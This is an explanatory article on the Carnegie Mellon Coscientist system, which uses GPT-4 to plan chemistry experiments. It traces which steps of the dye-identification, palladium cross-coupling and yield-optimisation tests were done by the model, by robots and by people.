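# Human work and unattended execution in the Coscientist chemistry experiments

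## What was Coscientist, and what equipment could it use?

Coscientist is an artificial intelligence system that plans chemistry experiments and writes the code to run them on laboratory machines. Gabe Gomes, an assistant professor of chemistry and chemical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, designed it with two doctoral students, Daniil Boiko and Robert MacKnight. It is built around GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text) that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The team connected the model to a web search, a Python interpreter, laboratory equipment manuals and some of the equipment itself.

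Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) first described Coscientist in a preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, dated 11 April 2023, four weeks after the release of GPT-4. They called the system "the Agent" and withheld the code and prompts for safety reasons. *Nature* received a manuscript on 20 April, accepted it on 27 October and published it on 20 December 2023 as *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. ChemistryViews lists a fourth author for this version, Ben Kline of Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL), a commercial laboratory that runs experiments submitted remotely as code. The list of tasks had also grown, and the university's announcement, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), includes running commands in a cloud laboratory and solving optimisation problems from existing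 data.

The best-known result is a pair of palladium-catalysed reactions that join carbon atoms, a type of chemistry recognised by the 2010 Nobel Prize. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, Stoughton quotes Gomes as saying that this was the first time "a non-organic intelligence planned, designed and executed this complex reaction". How accurate "executed" is depends on who filled the plates, who moved them, who started the machines and who could have stopped them.

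### From a prompt to an experiment

A person first writes a request in plain text. The preprint's glossary calls this person the "prompt-provider" and identifies them as one of the authors. The request goes to the Planner, the GPT-4 instance that decides the next action and writes the experiment code. In standing instructions, the authors tell the Planner to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all the quantities and then perform the reaction. The Planner acts by writing one of four commands.

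| Command | What the Planner adds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GOOGLE | a search query | A second language model searches the web, reads pages and returns a summary |
| PYTHON | a short program | A computer runs it in an isolated container and returns the output or the error message |
| DOCUMENTATION | a question about equipment | A search module returns the matching parts of the manual |
| EXPERIMENT | code or a procedure | Software passes the code to a machine, or a person receives written instructions |

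One of the logs in the preprint starts from the prompt "Synthesize ibuprofen." The Planner first issued a GOOGLE command with a query about synthesis routes, and got back a paragraph on the reaction of isobutylbenzene with acetic anhydride. It then issued another GOOGLE command for the conditions and proportions. The web-search module sent this query to Google, opened one of the results (an essay in a college's writing anthology) and condensed it into an answer. The Planner then used PYTHON to calculate the amounts needed for about 100 mg of ibuprofen, and got 65.1 mg of isobutylbenzene and 49.5 mg of acetic anhydride. This calculation assumes that all the starting material becomes ibuprofen, although the reaction is only the first step of the route. Finally, the Planner issued a DOCUMENTATION command for the experimental procedure. The log ends there without an EXPERIMENT command, so it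 shows only planning.

Every output returns to the Planner as a message, and the Planner can use it to choose its next action. This lets the system correct its own code. In a calculation for another reaction, the Planner wrote a program that relied on a software package missing from the computer. After receiving the error message, it rewrote the program in basic Python. The new version ran but displayed nothing, so the Planner added the missing print statement. Boiko and colleagues count this ability to correct code among the system's most remarkable. The Planner made these corrections without human help, but a failed calculation, unlike a failed reaction, wastes no materials and needs no cleanup.

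The logs follow OpenAI's chat format, in which the label "User" normally marks a person's words. Here, though, "User" marks the output of the other modules, and a person's request is labelled "Prompt". The command names are not entirely consistent either. In the log of a test with coloured liquids, the program for the laboratory robot follows the word CLOUD, which is not among the four commands listed in the preprint. The program itself is ordinary code for a benchtop robot.

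The EXPERIMENT command matters most for the division of labour. According to Boiko and colleagues, the module behind it either executes the generated code on the corresponding hardware or "just provides the synthetic procedure for manual experimentation". In the second case, a chemist carries out the procedure by hand. The Planner would have designed the experiment in both cases, and its command would look much the same, so an EXPERIMENT command in a log is not by itself evidence that a machine did the physical work.

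### Searching the manuals

A program for a laboratory robot has to use the exact names and settings that the robot's software accepts. GPT-4 had learned some of these from its training text, which ended in September 2021. MacKnight built the documentation search to supply the rest.

The robot used in most of the experiments has a Python programming interface, and the team divided the interface's manual into 14 sections. An OpenAI model called *ada* converted each section into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, even when their wording differs. When the Planner issues a DOCUMENTATION command, *ada* converts the question into a vector too, and the software sends the Planner the text of the sections whose vectors are closest to it. Together these sections can contain at most 7,800 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes),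 so that everything relevant can fit in a single message. For the tests of robot control, the team also put the manual's "Getting Started" page permanently in the Planner's instructions.

The search was most clearly useful for the heater–shaker, a module that heats and shakes the plate placed on it. The reactions needed heat and mixing, but GPT-4 could hardly have learned the module's commands from its training data, which ended a year before Opentrons, the robot's maker, announced the module on 30 September 2022. Boiko and colleagues call the search "critical" here, and they chose the module partly because it was too new for the model to succeed from memory alone. Even with access to the manual, the Planner first gave the module a wrong name in the palladium work, and looked up the right one afterwards.

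ECL's equipment posed a harder problem, because experiments there use the company's own Symbolic Lab Language (SLL), which GPT-4 did not know. The team gave the model ECL's guide to its experiment functions and asked which ones suited a task. A separate GPT-4 instance then condensed the full documentation for the selected functions and wrote a block of code for the Planner to use as a pattern. Boiko and colleagues report that the model identified correct functions in every case, though their standard for "correct" was generous. When asked how to find out what a complex mixture contains, the model listed 16 functions, from liquid chromatography to X-ray diffraction. When asked how to dissolve a sample, it offered six and left the choice to the person asking.

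### The robot and the cloud laboratory

The benchtop machine is the OT-2, a liquid-handling robot that moves measured volumes between wells under the control of a Python program. It is a metal box with windows and a transparent front door, 63 cm wide, 57 cm deep and 66 cm high. Opentrons says it weighs 48 kg and takes up half a standard laboratory bench. A flat deck inside has 11 numbered slots. According to Opentrons' *Robot Components*, a moving frame above the deck positions one or two pipettes to within a tenth of a millimetre. A pipette draws up a set volume of liquid through a disposable plastic tip and releases it elsewhere. Single-channel models for the OT-2 handle between 1 and 1,000 microlitres (thousandths of a millilitre).

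The liquids sit in plates, flat plastic blocks with rows of small wells. A common type has 96 wells, in eight rows lettered A to H and twelve numbered columns, so a program can refer to a well as "A1". In these experiments, a source plate held the stock solutions, and the robot made up samples or reactions in a target plate. The program, or protocol, lists the robot's operations in order. A typical passage of code in the preprint makes the robot pick up a tip, draw 10 microlitres from a well of the source plate, release them into a well of the target plate and drop the tip. The heater–shaker fills one slot of the deck. Opentrons states that it heats to 95 °C and shakes at 200 to 3,000 revolutions per minute.

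The OT-2 cannot fetch its own materials, so a person opens the front door and puts the plates, tips and modules in their slots. It also has no gripper, so it cannot move a plate during a run. According to Opentrons' *Moving Labware*, when a protocol calls for such a move, the robot pauses, a person moves the plate by hand, and the run continues only after that person presses a button to confirm. (The command for this belongs to a later version of the programming interface than the one named in the preprint's code, but the lack of a gripper is a hardware limitation.) Opentrons' April 2026 manual lists five kinds of module for the OT-2, which heat, cool, shake, filter air or hold magnetic beads. None of them analyses a sample, so a person or another machine has to take the plate or its contents to a measuring instrument to find out what is in a well.

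Starting the robot also usually involves a person. Opentrons' *Running Protocols* describes the ordinary procedure, in which the operator selects a protocol in an app, reviews the instruments and settings, and clicks "Start run". The app shows each step as the robot performs it, and the operator can pause or cancel. If an error occurs, the app halts the run until someone fixes the problem or abandons the run. The OT-2 also accepts commands from other software, so the click is customary but not required. The preprint's main text does not say whether Coscientist's protocols were started through the app or by other software.

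A cloud laboratory is much larger, a building full of instruments that customers use over the internet. *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, by Arias and Taylor, two Carnegie Mellon engineers who moved some of their own research to ECL, describes how one works. The customer writes an experiment as a series of function calls, such as one that mixes a sample and another that measures its mass. ECL's software turns these calls into detailed instructions and queues them according to which reagents and instruments are available. When the work ends, the data appear online.

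People do much of the work in between. Arias and Taylor call ECL's model "hybrid" because human operators work with the automated instruments and do the steps that have not been automated. When The Guardian toured the site south of San Francisco in September 2022, through a camera on a remote-controlled robot, more than 100 instruments were running at one in the morning. A few workers in blue coats were following instructions on screens and loading reagents and samples. They also unwrapped samples that had come by post and lifted containers too heavy for the robots. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* describes technicians with similar duties at cloud laboratories generally. The customer may never see these people, and a published result may well leave them out, but several people can still handle a run that a chemist ordered remotely. Kline's collaboration with the Carnegie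 Mellon team gave Coscientist access to this facility.

### Four kinds of human involvement

Phrases such as "without human intervention" can refer to quite different jobs. Suppose, for example, that a student has to measure the caffeine in a tea.

- **Setting up the task.** Her supervisor decides on the question and puts the tea, a solvent and some clean vials on the bench.
- **Physical handling.** The student weighs the leaves and carries the vials down the corridor to the instrument.
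- **Making experimental decisions.** She picks the temperature and the steeping time, and judges whether an odd reading deserves a repeat.
- **Approving or supervising a run.** The supervisor reads her plan before she switches on the hotplate, or stays nearby while it is hot.

With a system like Coscientist, one party can decide on a step and another can carry it out. A technician who carries a plate because the Planner's protocol requires it is carrying out a human-performed step, meaning a physical operation done by a person, whoever decided on it. A chemist who types a hint about the right catalyst is making an experimental decision without doing any of the physical work. Setting up an experiment can also involve deciding. For the palladium reactions, the researchers stocked the source plate with two catalysts and two bases, so the Planner had only two options for each.

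Approval and supervision also differ in timing. Pre-execution approval is permission that a person or a program gives after checking a protocol and before it runs. Someone who clicks "Start run" without reading the protocol has not approved it in this sense. Supervision happens during the run, and much of it is barely conscious. Arias and Taylor found that when they worked remotely, they lost the many small checks that researchers make at the bench out of habit, and that they noticed these checks only once they could no longer make them.

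Unattended execution, the strictest of these ideas, means a run in which no person acts, decides or stands ready to intervene between submission and result. A person can set up the task beforehand, but a run is not unattended if someone carries a plate halfway through. The preprint's statement of who did what shows why these distinctions are needed. According to the statement, Boiko "assisted and oversaw the Agent's scientific experiments". Overseeing means supervising, but assisting might mean loading a plate, choosing a temperature or restarting a stalled robot, and the statement does not specify which.

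## What did people do in the food-colouring and plate-reader tests?

Before attempting any chemistry, the Carnegie Mellon team tried Coscientist on coloured liquids. In the simpler tests, the Planner had to make the OT-2 draw figures in a plate of wells. In a harder test, it had to find out which of three wells held the red, the yellow and the blue dye, using a plate reader, an instrument that shines light through each well and records how much the liquid absorbs. The preprint includes a log of the harder test from the request to the answer, so readers can work out who or what did most of the steps.

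Boiko and colleagues turned off internet access for all these tests. The Planner still had the robot's manual, but any information it used about dyes and light had to come from GPT-4's training or from the people who wrote messages to it.

### Drawing in a plate

Stoughton lists four requests: "draw a red cross," "draw a blue diagonal," "draw a 3x3 rectangle using yellow" and "color every other row with one color of your choice." The preprint has "line" instead of "row" in the last request, so the stripes could run across the plate or down it. A plate with 8 rows and 12 columns has no straight diagonal of wells from corner to corner, so the Planner had to decide where the blue diagonal should start and end.

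Besides the request, the person supplied a description of the set-up and some hints. The *Nature* article mentions one hint, that the minimum visible volume was 10 microlitres. The Planner had no camera, so it could not determine this itself. The OT-2 can dispense much smaller volumes, so without the hint the Planner could have written correct code that drew a cross with too little liquid to see.

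The person chose the figure, usually chose the colour, and told the Planner what a human eye would need to see it. The Planner turned the figure into a list of wells and volumes, then wrote the program that the OT-2 ran to dispense the liquid. Someone also had to fill the containers and load the deck.

People also judged the drawings. Boiko and colleagues write that the requests led to "mostly accurate protocols" and that the results closely resembled what the person had asked for. They do not give a score or a number of attempts in the main text. "Mostly" implies that some of the code contained mistakes, but they do not say there whether anyone corrected it.

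### Finding three dyes

The prompt for the harder test listed the three colours and the three source-plate wells where they might be (A1, B1 and C1). The Planner's task was to design an experiment to find the position of each colour. Stoughton makes the task sound harder than it was, as though the system also had to discover which colours were present. If each well held one dye, there were six possible arrangements, so a blind guess had a one-in-six chance of being right.

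The printed prompt has a placeholder instead of the description of the set-up. The missing text probably listed the equipment, because the Planner's code puts specific plates and tip racks in specific slots. It may also have explained how to request a measurement, which the Planner did with UVVIS, another command missing from the preprint's list.

The program first makes the OT-2 move 10 microlitres from each source well to a separate well in the target plate, with a fresh tip each time. The robot then adds 290 microlitres of water to each sample and mixes it by drawing up and releasing 200 microlitres five times. This dilutes each dye 30-fold, to a final volume of 300 microlitres. The job takes six tips and 27 pipetting commands.

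The Planner gave no reason for the dilution, but it was sensible. Absorbance is A = log₁₀(I₀/I), where I₀ and I are the intensities of the light entering and leaving the sample. For the same depth of liquid, absorbance is proportional to the concentration of the dye. A sample with an absorbance of 6 lets through only a millionth of the light, too little for an ordinary plate reader to measure well. After a 30-fold dilution, the absorbance is 0.2 and about 63% of the light gets through. Dilution normally doesn't change the wavelength of strongest absorption, which was all the Planner needed to identify each dye.

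The last line of the code requested a UV-Vis reading, which measures absorbance across ultraviolet and visible wavelengths. The Planner then received a message with the name of a data file. The file held an 8 × 12 × 41 array of numbers, for the plate's 8 rows and 12 columns and for 41 wavelengths from 350 to 750 nanometres in steps of 10. Only 123 of these 3,936 numbers came from wells containing dye.

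The Planner wrote a second program to pick out the three relevant spectra and find the peak in each. The peaks were at 530, 430 and 630 nanometres, in green, violet-blue and red light. A dye that absorbs green light looks red, one that absorbs violet-blue looks yellow, and one that absorbs red looks blue. The Planner also had to keep track of the wells, because the samples had moved from a column of the source plate to a row of the target plate. It concluded that the red dye was in A1, the yellow in B1 and the blue in C1, which Boiko and colleagues report was correct.

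| Step | Who or what did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Set the problem and name the dyes and wells | Person | The prompt |
| Fill the source wells and load plates, tips and water | Person, by inference | The OT-2 cannot load its own deck |
| Choose the volumes and write the code | Planner | The code in the log |
| Start the OT-2 | Unassigned | An operator or other software could do this |
| Transfer, dilute and mix the samples | OT-2 | The commands in the code |
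| Request a reading | Planner | The last line of the code |
| Carry the target plate to the reader | Unassigned, probably a person | The OT-2 has no gripper |
| Start the reader | Unassigned | A person or software could do this |
| Measure the absorbance | Plate reader | The spectra in the preprint |
| Save and deliver the data file | Unassigned | A person or a script could do this |
| Write the hint about colours | Person, by inference | It fits only this kind of problem |
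| Write the analysis program | Planner | The code in the log |
| Run the analysis program | Computer | The output in the log |
| Match the dyes to the source wells | Planner | The final message |
| Check the answer | Person, by inference | Someone had to know the true positions |

### Carrying the plate and delivering the data

Boiko and colleagues write that, midway through the experiment, the Planner "requested UV-Vis measurements to be performed" and afterwards "was provided with a file name". They do not name anyone who performed the measurements or provided the file name.

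The plate had to leave the OT-2 to be read, and a person must have carried it to the reader unless the laboratory had another robot that the preprint does not mention. The Planner's code contains no command for moving the plate. Even a gripper could not have taken it to the reader, because Opentrons notes that the gripper cannot reach outside the machine.

It is harder to tell who or what produced the data file. Somebody may have started the reader, exported the readings and converted them into an array for Python, or a script may have done some of this automatically. Boiko's role of assisting and overseeing the experiments could include all of these steps, but the preprint does not link him or anyone else to them.

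Stoughton instead writes that Coscientist "wrote code to robotically pass the mystery color plate to the spectrophotometer." The code in the preprint does not do this. The mystery plate was the source plate, but the Planner asked for a reading of the diluted samples in the target plate. Stoughton also introduces the test straight after the team's partnership with ECL, which could suggest that the test took place there. However, the code is for an OT-2, and in the preprint Boiko and colleagues thank ECL's staff only for help with the company's documentation. The log may have added to the confusion, because the Planner wrote that it would "perform a UV-Vis measurement" when it could only ask for one.

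Laboratories could already automate the moving of plates between instruments in 2023. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that also mixed dyes in an OT-2. A robotic arm on a rail carried the plate between the OT-2 and a camera, another machine supplied new plates, and a set of pumps refilled the dyes. The longest run produced 128 colours in 8 hours and 12 minutes without human intervention. Moving samples between instruments took about three of those hours.

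That run consisted of 387 commands, but the number is not comparable with the 27 in Coscientist's code. Ginsburg and colleagues count a series of actions by one instrument as a single command if the instrument needs no further input from the control system, so Coscientist's whole dilution protocol would count as one. The Argonne system needed less human handling than Coscientist did in the dye test, but it did not have to design an experiment or write a program. People had written its workflows in advance, and an algorithm chose only the proportions of dye for the next sample.

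Newer equipment can also deliver the data automatically. Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader Module* describes a reader that sits on the deck of the Flex, an Opentrons robot with an optional gripper, and passes its readings directly to the running protocol. According to Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader*, the gripper moves plates on and off the reader, which covers wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. All three peaks in the dye test fall within that range. *NIMO Controller* (2026) uses red, yellow and blue food dyes, a pipette mounted on a robotic arm, and a camera to measure the colours. The same software controls the arm, the pipette and the camera, so it can order both the mixing and the measurement.

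### The hint about colours

The message about the data file ended with an instruction: "Think about how would different colors absorb first." The *Nature* article calls this a guiding prompt that Coscientist required. Stoughton writes that the researchers "had to give Coscientist a little nudge". In the preprint, the instruction appears only in the log, not in the main text.

The hint steers the Planner away from the easy mistake of matching each peak to the colour of light at that wavelength, though it does not give away the answer. Light at 630 nanometres is red, so the third sample would seem to be the red dye, but it is the blue one. Light at 430 nanometres is violet-blue, so the second sample would seem to be blue, but it is yellow. That would leave yellow for the first sample, which is red. All three answers would be wrong even though the robot, the reader and the analysis program had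 worked properly.

The Planner began its next message with the principle it needed, that a coloured substance absorbs light of the complementary colours, and then wrote the program to find the peaks. GPT-4 clearly had the relevant knowledge, since it stated the principle without a web search or an explanation from anyone. The person added the advice to use that knowledge before interpreting the data.

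Asking a model to recall a principle first can improve its answers. In *Take a Step Back*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) tested this on high-school science questions. GPT-4 got 69.4% of the physics questions right when given only the question, and 84.5% when the prompt also included a worked example and had it state the relevant principles first. In chemistry, its score rose from 80.9% to 85.6%. The general instruction "Let's think step by step" did nearly as well, with 82.9% in physics and 85.3% in chemistry.

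These results make it plausible that the Planner needed a hint, though the preprint contains no run of the dye test without one. They also show that the hint was fairly generous, because the person who wrote the hint about colours had already worked out which principle applied, whereas Zheng and colleagues left the model to do that for each question.

How the hint reached the Planner is less clear. It appears in a message labelled "User", which should mean it came from another module, not a person. But the labels are not entirely reliable. In the log of a request for phosgene, a toxic gas, one "User" message contains a refusal to help "as an AI", which reads like the language model's own output.

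Software may well have produced part of the message about the data, since it sent the Planner other feedback that included advice. The Planner corrected the program with the missing print statement after receiving the reply "Python returned nothing. Use print() function." That advice suits any program that displays nothing, so the team could have written it once for every run. The sentence about colours is useful only when the task involves colour and absorption, so someone must have written it with this sort of problem in mind, either during the run or beforehand.

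If a person typed the hint during the run, that person intervened in interpreting the data, which is an experimental decision. If the team stored it beforehand, it was part of setting up the task. Either way, the hint helped with reasoning, which carrying the plate did not. A person can carry a plate without knowing anything about dyes, and replacing that person with a robotic arm would not change the readings or the Planner's task. The hint also left the readings unchanged, but it could change the conclusion the Planner drew from them.

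A laboratory can replace the person who carries the plate by buying a robotic arm or a reader that fits on the deck, but replacing the hint takes a model that applies the principle unprompted. Newer models may be better at this. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), recent models consistently write out their reasoning step by step without being asked, and it is unclear whether models specialised in reasoning still benefit from the traditional prompts. That work concerns mathematics problems, so it does not show whether such a model would identify the dyes without the hint.

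## Who did what in the palladium cross-coupling work?

Boiko and colleagues went on from dyes to two chemical reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It is harder to see whether a reaction has worked than whether a robot has drawn a red cross, because the product is often a colourless substance in a colourless liquid, and a chemist has to measure it to know that it is there. This time the researchers gave the Planner access to the internet, to see whether it could combine facts from the web with its own calculations and code.

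### The two reactions

Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings both use palladium to join two carbon fragments. One fragment comes from an aryl halide, a molecule with a halogen such as bromine or iodine attached to a flat ring of carbon atoms. In a Suzuki coupling, the other fragment comes from a boronic acid, which has a boron atom where the new bond will form. In a Sonogashira coupling, it comes from an alkyne with its carbon–carbon triple bond at the end of the molecule.

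The palladium first inserts itself between the ring and the halogen, a step called oxidative addition. It then picks up the other fragment with the help of a base. Finally, the two fragments bond to each other and leave, and the palladium can repeat the cycle, so a small amount is enough. Aryl iodides usually react faster than aryl bromides because iodine comes off the ring more easily.

The simplest Suzuki coupling joins phenylboronic acid to bromobenzene and gives biphenyl, two benzene rings bonded directly to each other. The simplest Sonogashira coupling joins phenylacetylene to iodobenzene and gives tolane, in which a triple bond links the two rings. Chemists have run both reactions many times, and workable conditions are easy to find online. The experiment therefore tested whether the Planner could put together a sound procedure for known chemistry.

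### Filling the source plate

People supplied the chemicals. Boiko and colleagues thank five research groups at Carnegie Mellon for providing some of them, so someone had to work out what was needed, ask for it and collect it.

People also decided what the Planner could choose from. The source plate held two coupling partners (phenylboronic acid and phenylacetylene), four aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and one solvent. If a reaction takes one coupling partner, one aryl halide, one catalyst and one base, there are 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible combinations, half of which contain the wrong partner for the reaction in question. A chemist planning a coupling from scratch can order thousands of aryl halides and a great many catalysts, so the researchers had done most of the narrowing before the Planner began. This was normal for the field. According to the review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials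 Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most studies of language models in catalysis are still proofs of concept with constrained tasks, hand-picked tools and substantial human oversight.

Choosing from a set of ready-made solutions also suited the robot, an OT-2, which cannot weigh powders. Phenylboronic acid is a solid at room temperature, so someone must have weighed it and dissolved it. Boiko and colleagues begin their account with the stock solutions already in the plate. They do not say in the main text who made the solutions, pipetted them into the wells or put the plate on the deck.

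Whoever filled the plate had some influence over the result, because the Planner could not inspect the wells and relied on a description of their contents. If someone had swapped two of the solutions, a correct program would have mixed the wrong reagents, and the log would have looked the same.

More recent systems include a safeguard against this. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that runs experiments on several platforms, including a flow-chemistry robot that pumps reagents through narrow tubes. The robot's control software will not start any chemistry until an on-site technician has logged in and certified that the vials are in the right places. The main text of Boiko and colleagues' preprint does not describe a comparable check of the source plate.

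### Planning the reactions

The Planner first searched the web for the two reactions, their usual conditions and the proportions of the ingredients. It then matched each reaction with the correct partner, phenylboronic acid for the Suzuki coupling and phenylacetylene for the Sonogashira. It chose bromobenzene from the aryl halides for the Suzuki coupling and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira. It selected a catalyst of palladium bound to an N-heterocyclic carbene, a ring-shaped molecule that helps keep the metal active, because it considered this the more efficient and modern option. It used triethylamine as the base.

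Next it calculated how much of each stock solution the robot should dispense. The volume is V = n/c, where n is the amount the reaction needs and c is the concentration of the solution. For example, the robot needs 20 microlitres of a 0.5 mole per litre solution to deliver 10 micromoles. The arithmetic is easy, but it has to be right for every ingredient, and it depends on the concentrations of the solutions that people in the laboratory had prepared.

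The Planner then wrote the protocol, which ran after the Planner corrected a wrong method name for the heater–shaker. There is no record of anyone suggesting the correction or any of the reagent choices.

When the team asked for the same experiment again, the Planner did not always choose the same reagents. In some runs it picked *p*-nitroiodobenzene, an aryl iodide with a nitro group, because it undergoes oxidative addition readily. In others it picked bromobenzene because it is reactive but less toxic than aryl iodides. A chemist might reasonably give either reason.

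Variation of this kind comes from the way a language model produces text. At each point the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on a setting called the temperature. The probability of token *i* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose that only "iodobenzene" and "bromobenzene" are in the running, each counts as a single token, and the score of "iodobenzene" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "iodobenzene" 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, it does so more than 99% of the time. In another planning test, in which the Planner had to study the mechanism of a Suzuki reaction, Boiko and colleagues attribute its changing suggestions of catalysts and bases to a high temperature setting.

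They see the variation as an opportunity, since researchers could repeat a plan many times to build up a fuller picture of the model's reasoning. It also leaves a gap in the record of who decided what, because a physical run tests only one plan. If the team had several plans with different reagents and chose which one to send to the robot, a person made an experimental decision. The preprint's main text does not say whether they did this or ran the first plan the model produced.

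OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*, which describes a later project, gives a fuller record of what people did. A model proposed ways to improve the Chan–Lam coupling, and a second system turned the chosen proposal into grids of experiments. OpenAI states that people made slight corrections to these grids. The largest was to avoid the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide, because chemists feared it would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. OpenAI calls the workflow "near-autonomous", and readers can use its account of the corrections to judge that description.

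### Running the robot and moving the plates

The OT-2 transferred the reagents into the wells of the target plate on the heater–shaker, which then heated and shook the mixtures. A chemist would otherwise have done this with a hand pipette and a hotplate.

In the *Nature* article, the team adds that "plates were moved manually", in a passage that also includes the phrase "no human decision-making". This confirms that people handled the plates in this work, which was unclear from the preprint. The statement doesn't specify which plates they moved or when.

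Whether the robot could have worked unattended depends on when the target plate was put on the heater–shaker. In the preprint's layout, the plate was there from the start, so the robot could fill and heat it without anyone touching it. People would only have had to place the plates beforehand and remove the target plate afterwards. If somebody moved a plate between dispensing and heating, a person was also needed partway through the run.

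Neither possibility implies that the room was empty. Most chemists would want to watch a robot that heats volatile solvents, and Boiko's role included overseeing the experiments.

### Identifying the products

The team used gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC–MS) to find out what was in the wells. The instrument vaporises a little of the mixture and sends it through a long, thin tube, and different compounds emerge at different times. It then gives the emerging molecules an electric charge, which breaks many of them apart, and measures the masses of the pieces. The time a compound takes to emerge depends on the tube and on how quickly the instrument heats it, so the pattern of masses is better evidence of what the compound is.

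The GC–MS instrument belonged to another part of the university's chemistry department. Boiko and colleagues thank Kevin Noonan and Dhruv Sharma, of the Noonan group, for access to chemicals and to the instrument. They do not say who took samples from the plate, prepared them and loaded them into the instrument. A person most likely did all of this, because people moved the plates and the OT-2 could not reach the instrument.

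According to the *Nature* article, the Suzuki mixture gave a signal for biphenyl at 9.53 minutes and the Sonogashira mixture gave one for tolane at 12.92 minutes. These products fit the Planner's choice of bromobenzene and iodobenzene. Using *p*-nitroiodobenzene would have given heavier products with a nitro group.

The signals identify the products but do not show how well the reactions worked. A well would produce a signal at 9.53 minutes whether 5% or 95% of its bromobenzene had reacted. Chemists measure success by the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could have given. To get a yield from GC–MS, someone has to compare the size of the signal with the signals from known amounts of the same compound. The main text gives no yield for these runs.

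Biphenyl is also weaker evidence than tolane, because two molecules of phenylboronic acid can join to form it when palladium is present, especially if air gets in. The biphenyl signal alone therefore cannot prove that bromobenzene reacted. A well without bromobenzene would have resolved this, and so would a run with *p*-nitroiodobenzene, since only the intended coupling could have produced a nitro-substituted biphenyl. Boiko and colleagues do not mention either test in the preprint's main text. The Suzuki coupling is dependable and probably worked, but the Sonogashira result is more convincing because phenylacetylene, which can also join to itself, forms a heavier molecule that is easy to tell apart from tolane.

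In the dye test, the Planner received the spectra and worked out the answer. For the cross-coupling reactions, the preprint's main text does not mention anyone returning the GC–MS data to the Planner. Its documentation module could search a GC–MS instrument's manual, among others, but none of the Planner's four commands was a request for a measurement. It seems that people read the chromatograms and concluded that the reactions had worked, and that the Planner's part ended with a protocol that ran.

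| Step | Who or what did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the two reactions and write the request | People | The team designed the problem |
| Obtain the chemicals | People | The acknowledgements |
| Decide which reagents to offer | People | The plate was ready before the Planner began |
| Make the stock solutions and fill the source plate | People, by inference | The OT-2 cannot weigh solids |
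| Place the plates on the deck | People | "Plates were moved manually" |
| Search for conditions and proportions | Planner and web-search module | The preprint |
| Choose the reagents from the menu | Planner | The preprint |
| Calculate the volumes and write the protocol | Planner | The preprint |
| Correct the method name | Planner, using the manual | The preprint and the *Nature* article |
| Choose which plan to run | Unassigned | The plans varied between runs |
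| Start the OT-2 | Unassigned | An operator or other software could do this |
| Dispense, heat and shake | OT-2 and heater–shaker | The preprint |
| Remove the target plate | People | "Plates were moved manually" |
| Prepare and load the GC–MS samples | Unassigned, probably a person | The instrument was separate from the OT-2 |
| Separate and measure the compounds | GC–MS instrument | The chromatograms |
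| Decide that the products had formed | People, by inference | No sign that the Planner received the data |

### Optimising without new reactions

The university's announcement also credits Coscientist with solving optimisation problems from existing data. This was a separate test, for which nobody ran a new reaction, and the Planner was not improving its own palladium reactions.

The team took two published datasets in which chemists had already measured the yield for every combination of conditions the model could choose. The model named a combination, software looked up the yield the chemists had recorded, and the model used that yield to choose its next combination. It had at most 20 turns, which the *Nature* article gives as 5.2% of the combinations in one dataset and 6.9% in the other, so the datasets contained about 385 and 290 combinations.

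To score each guess, the team used the normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − mean) / (maximum − mean)

The mean and maximum are taken over all the yields in the dataset. Suppose the mean yield is 40% and the maximum is 90%. A guess with a yield of 80% scores (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8. A guess that matches the mean scores 0, the best guess scores 1, and a guess with a yield of 20% scores −0.4. A model that chose at random would therefore average about 0 over many turns, and a rising score suggests that a model is choosing better conditions as it goes.

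The team compared GPT-4 with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing experiments. A Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the yield of each untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is, and picks a combination that looks promising or informative. GPT-4 had the higher normalised advantage. But the team cautions that the two methods may differ in how much they explore unfamiliar conditions rather than exploit good ones, so the gap may not reflect how well they perform.

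A small example shows why this caution is serious. Suppose the mean and maximum are the same as before, and one search gets yields of 60%, 65% and 70% while another gets 10%, 25% and 90%. The average score is 0.5 for the first search and about 0.03 for the second. Yet a chemist who wanted a good recipe would prefer the second search, because it found the best conditions in the dataset.

It is also unclear how far a language model learns from the yields it receives. The datasets were public, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the results, and the model certainly had general knowledge of which catalysts and bases tend to work. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu separated learning from prior knowledge by giving language models shuffled results, so that the outcome of one experiment appeared under another. A model that learns from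 feedback should do worse with shuffled results, but these models did just as well as before. Established statistical methods also beat them consistently. The models were open-source ones, and the tasks concerned genes and molecular properties, so the result does not carry over directly to GPT-4 and reaction yields. Still, the shuffling control seems worth running on any test of this sort.

Other results are more favourable to language models. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, a 2026 paper from the University of Liverpool, combinations of a language model and Bayesian optimisation outperformed Bayesian optimisation alone on two benchmarks, a hydrogen-producing reaction with ten adjustable quantities and a simulated game of pétanque with seven. The language model helped most early on, when there were few results to learn from.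 Möller and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the literature and combine the two methods in their own system.

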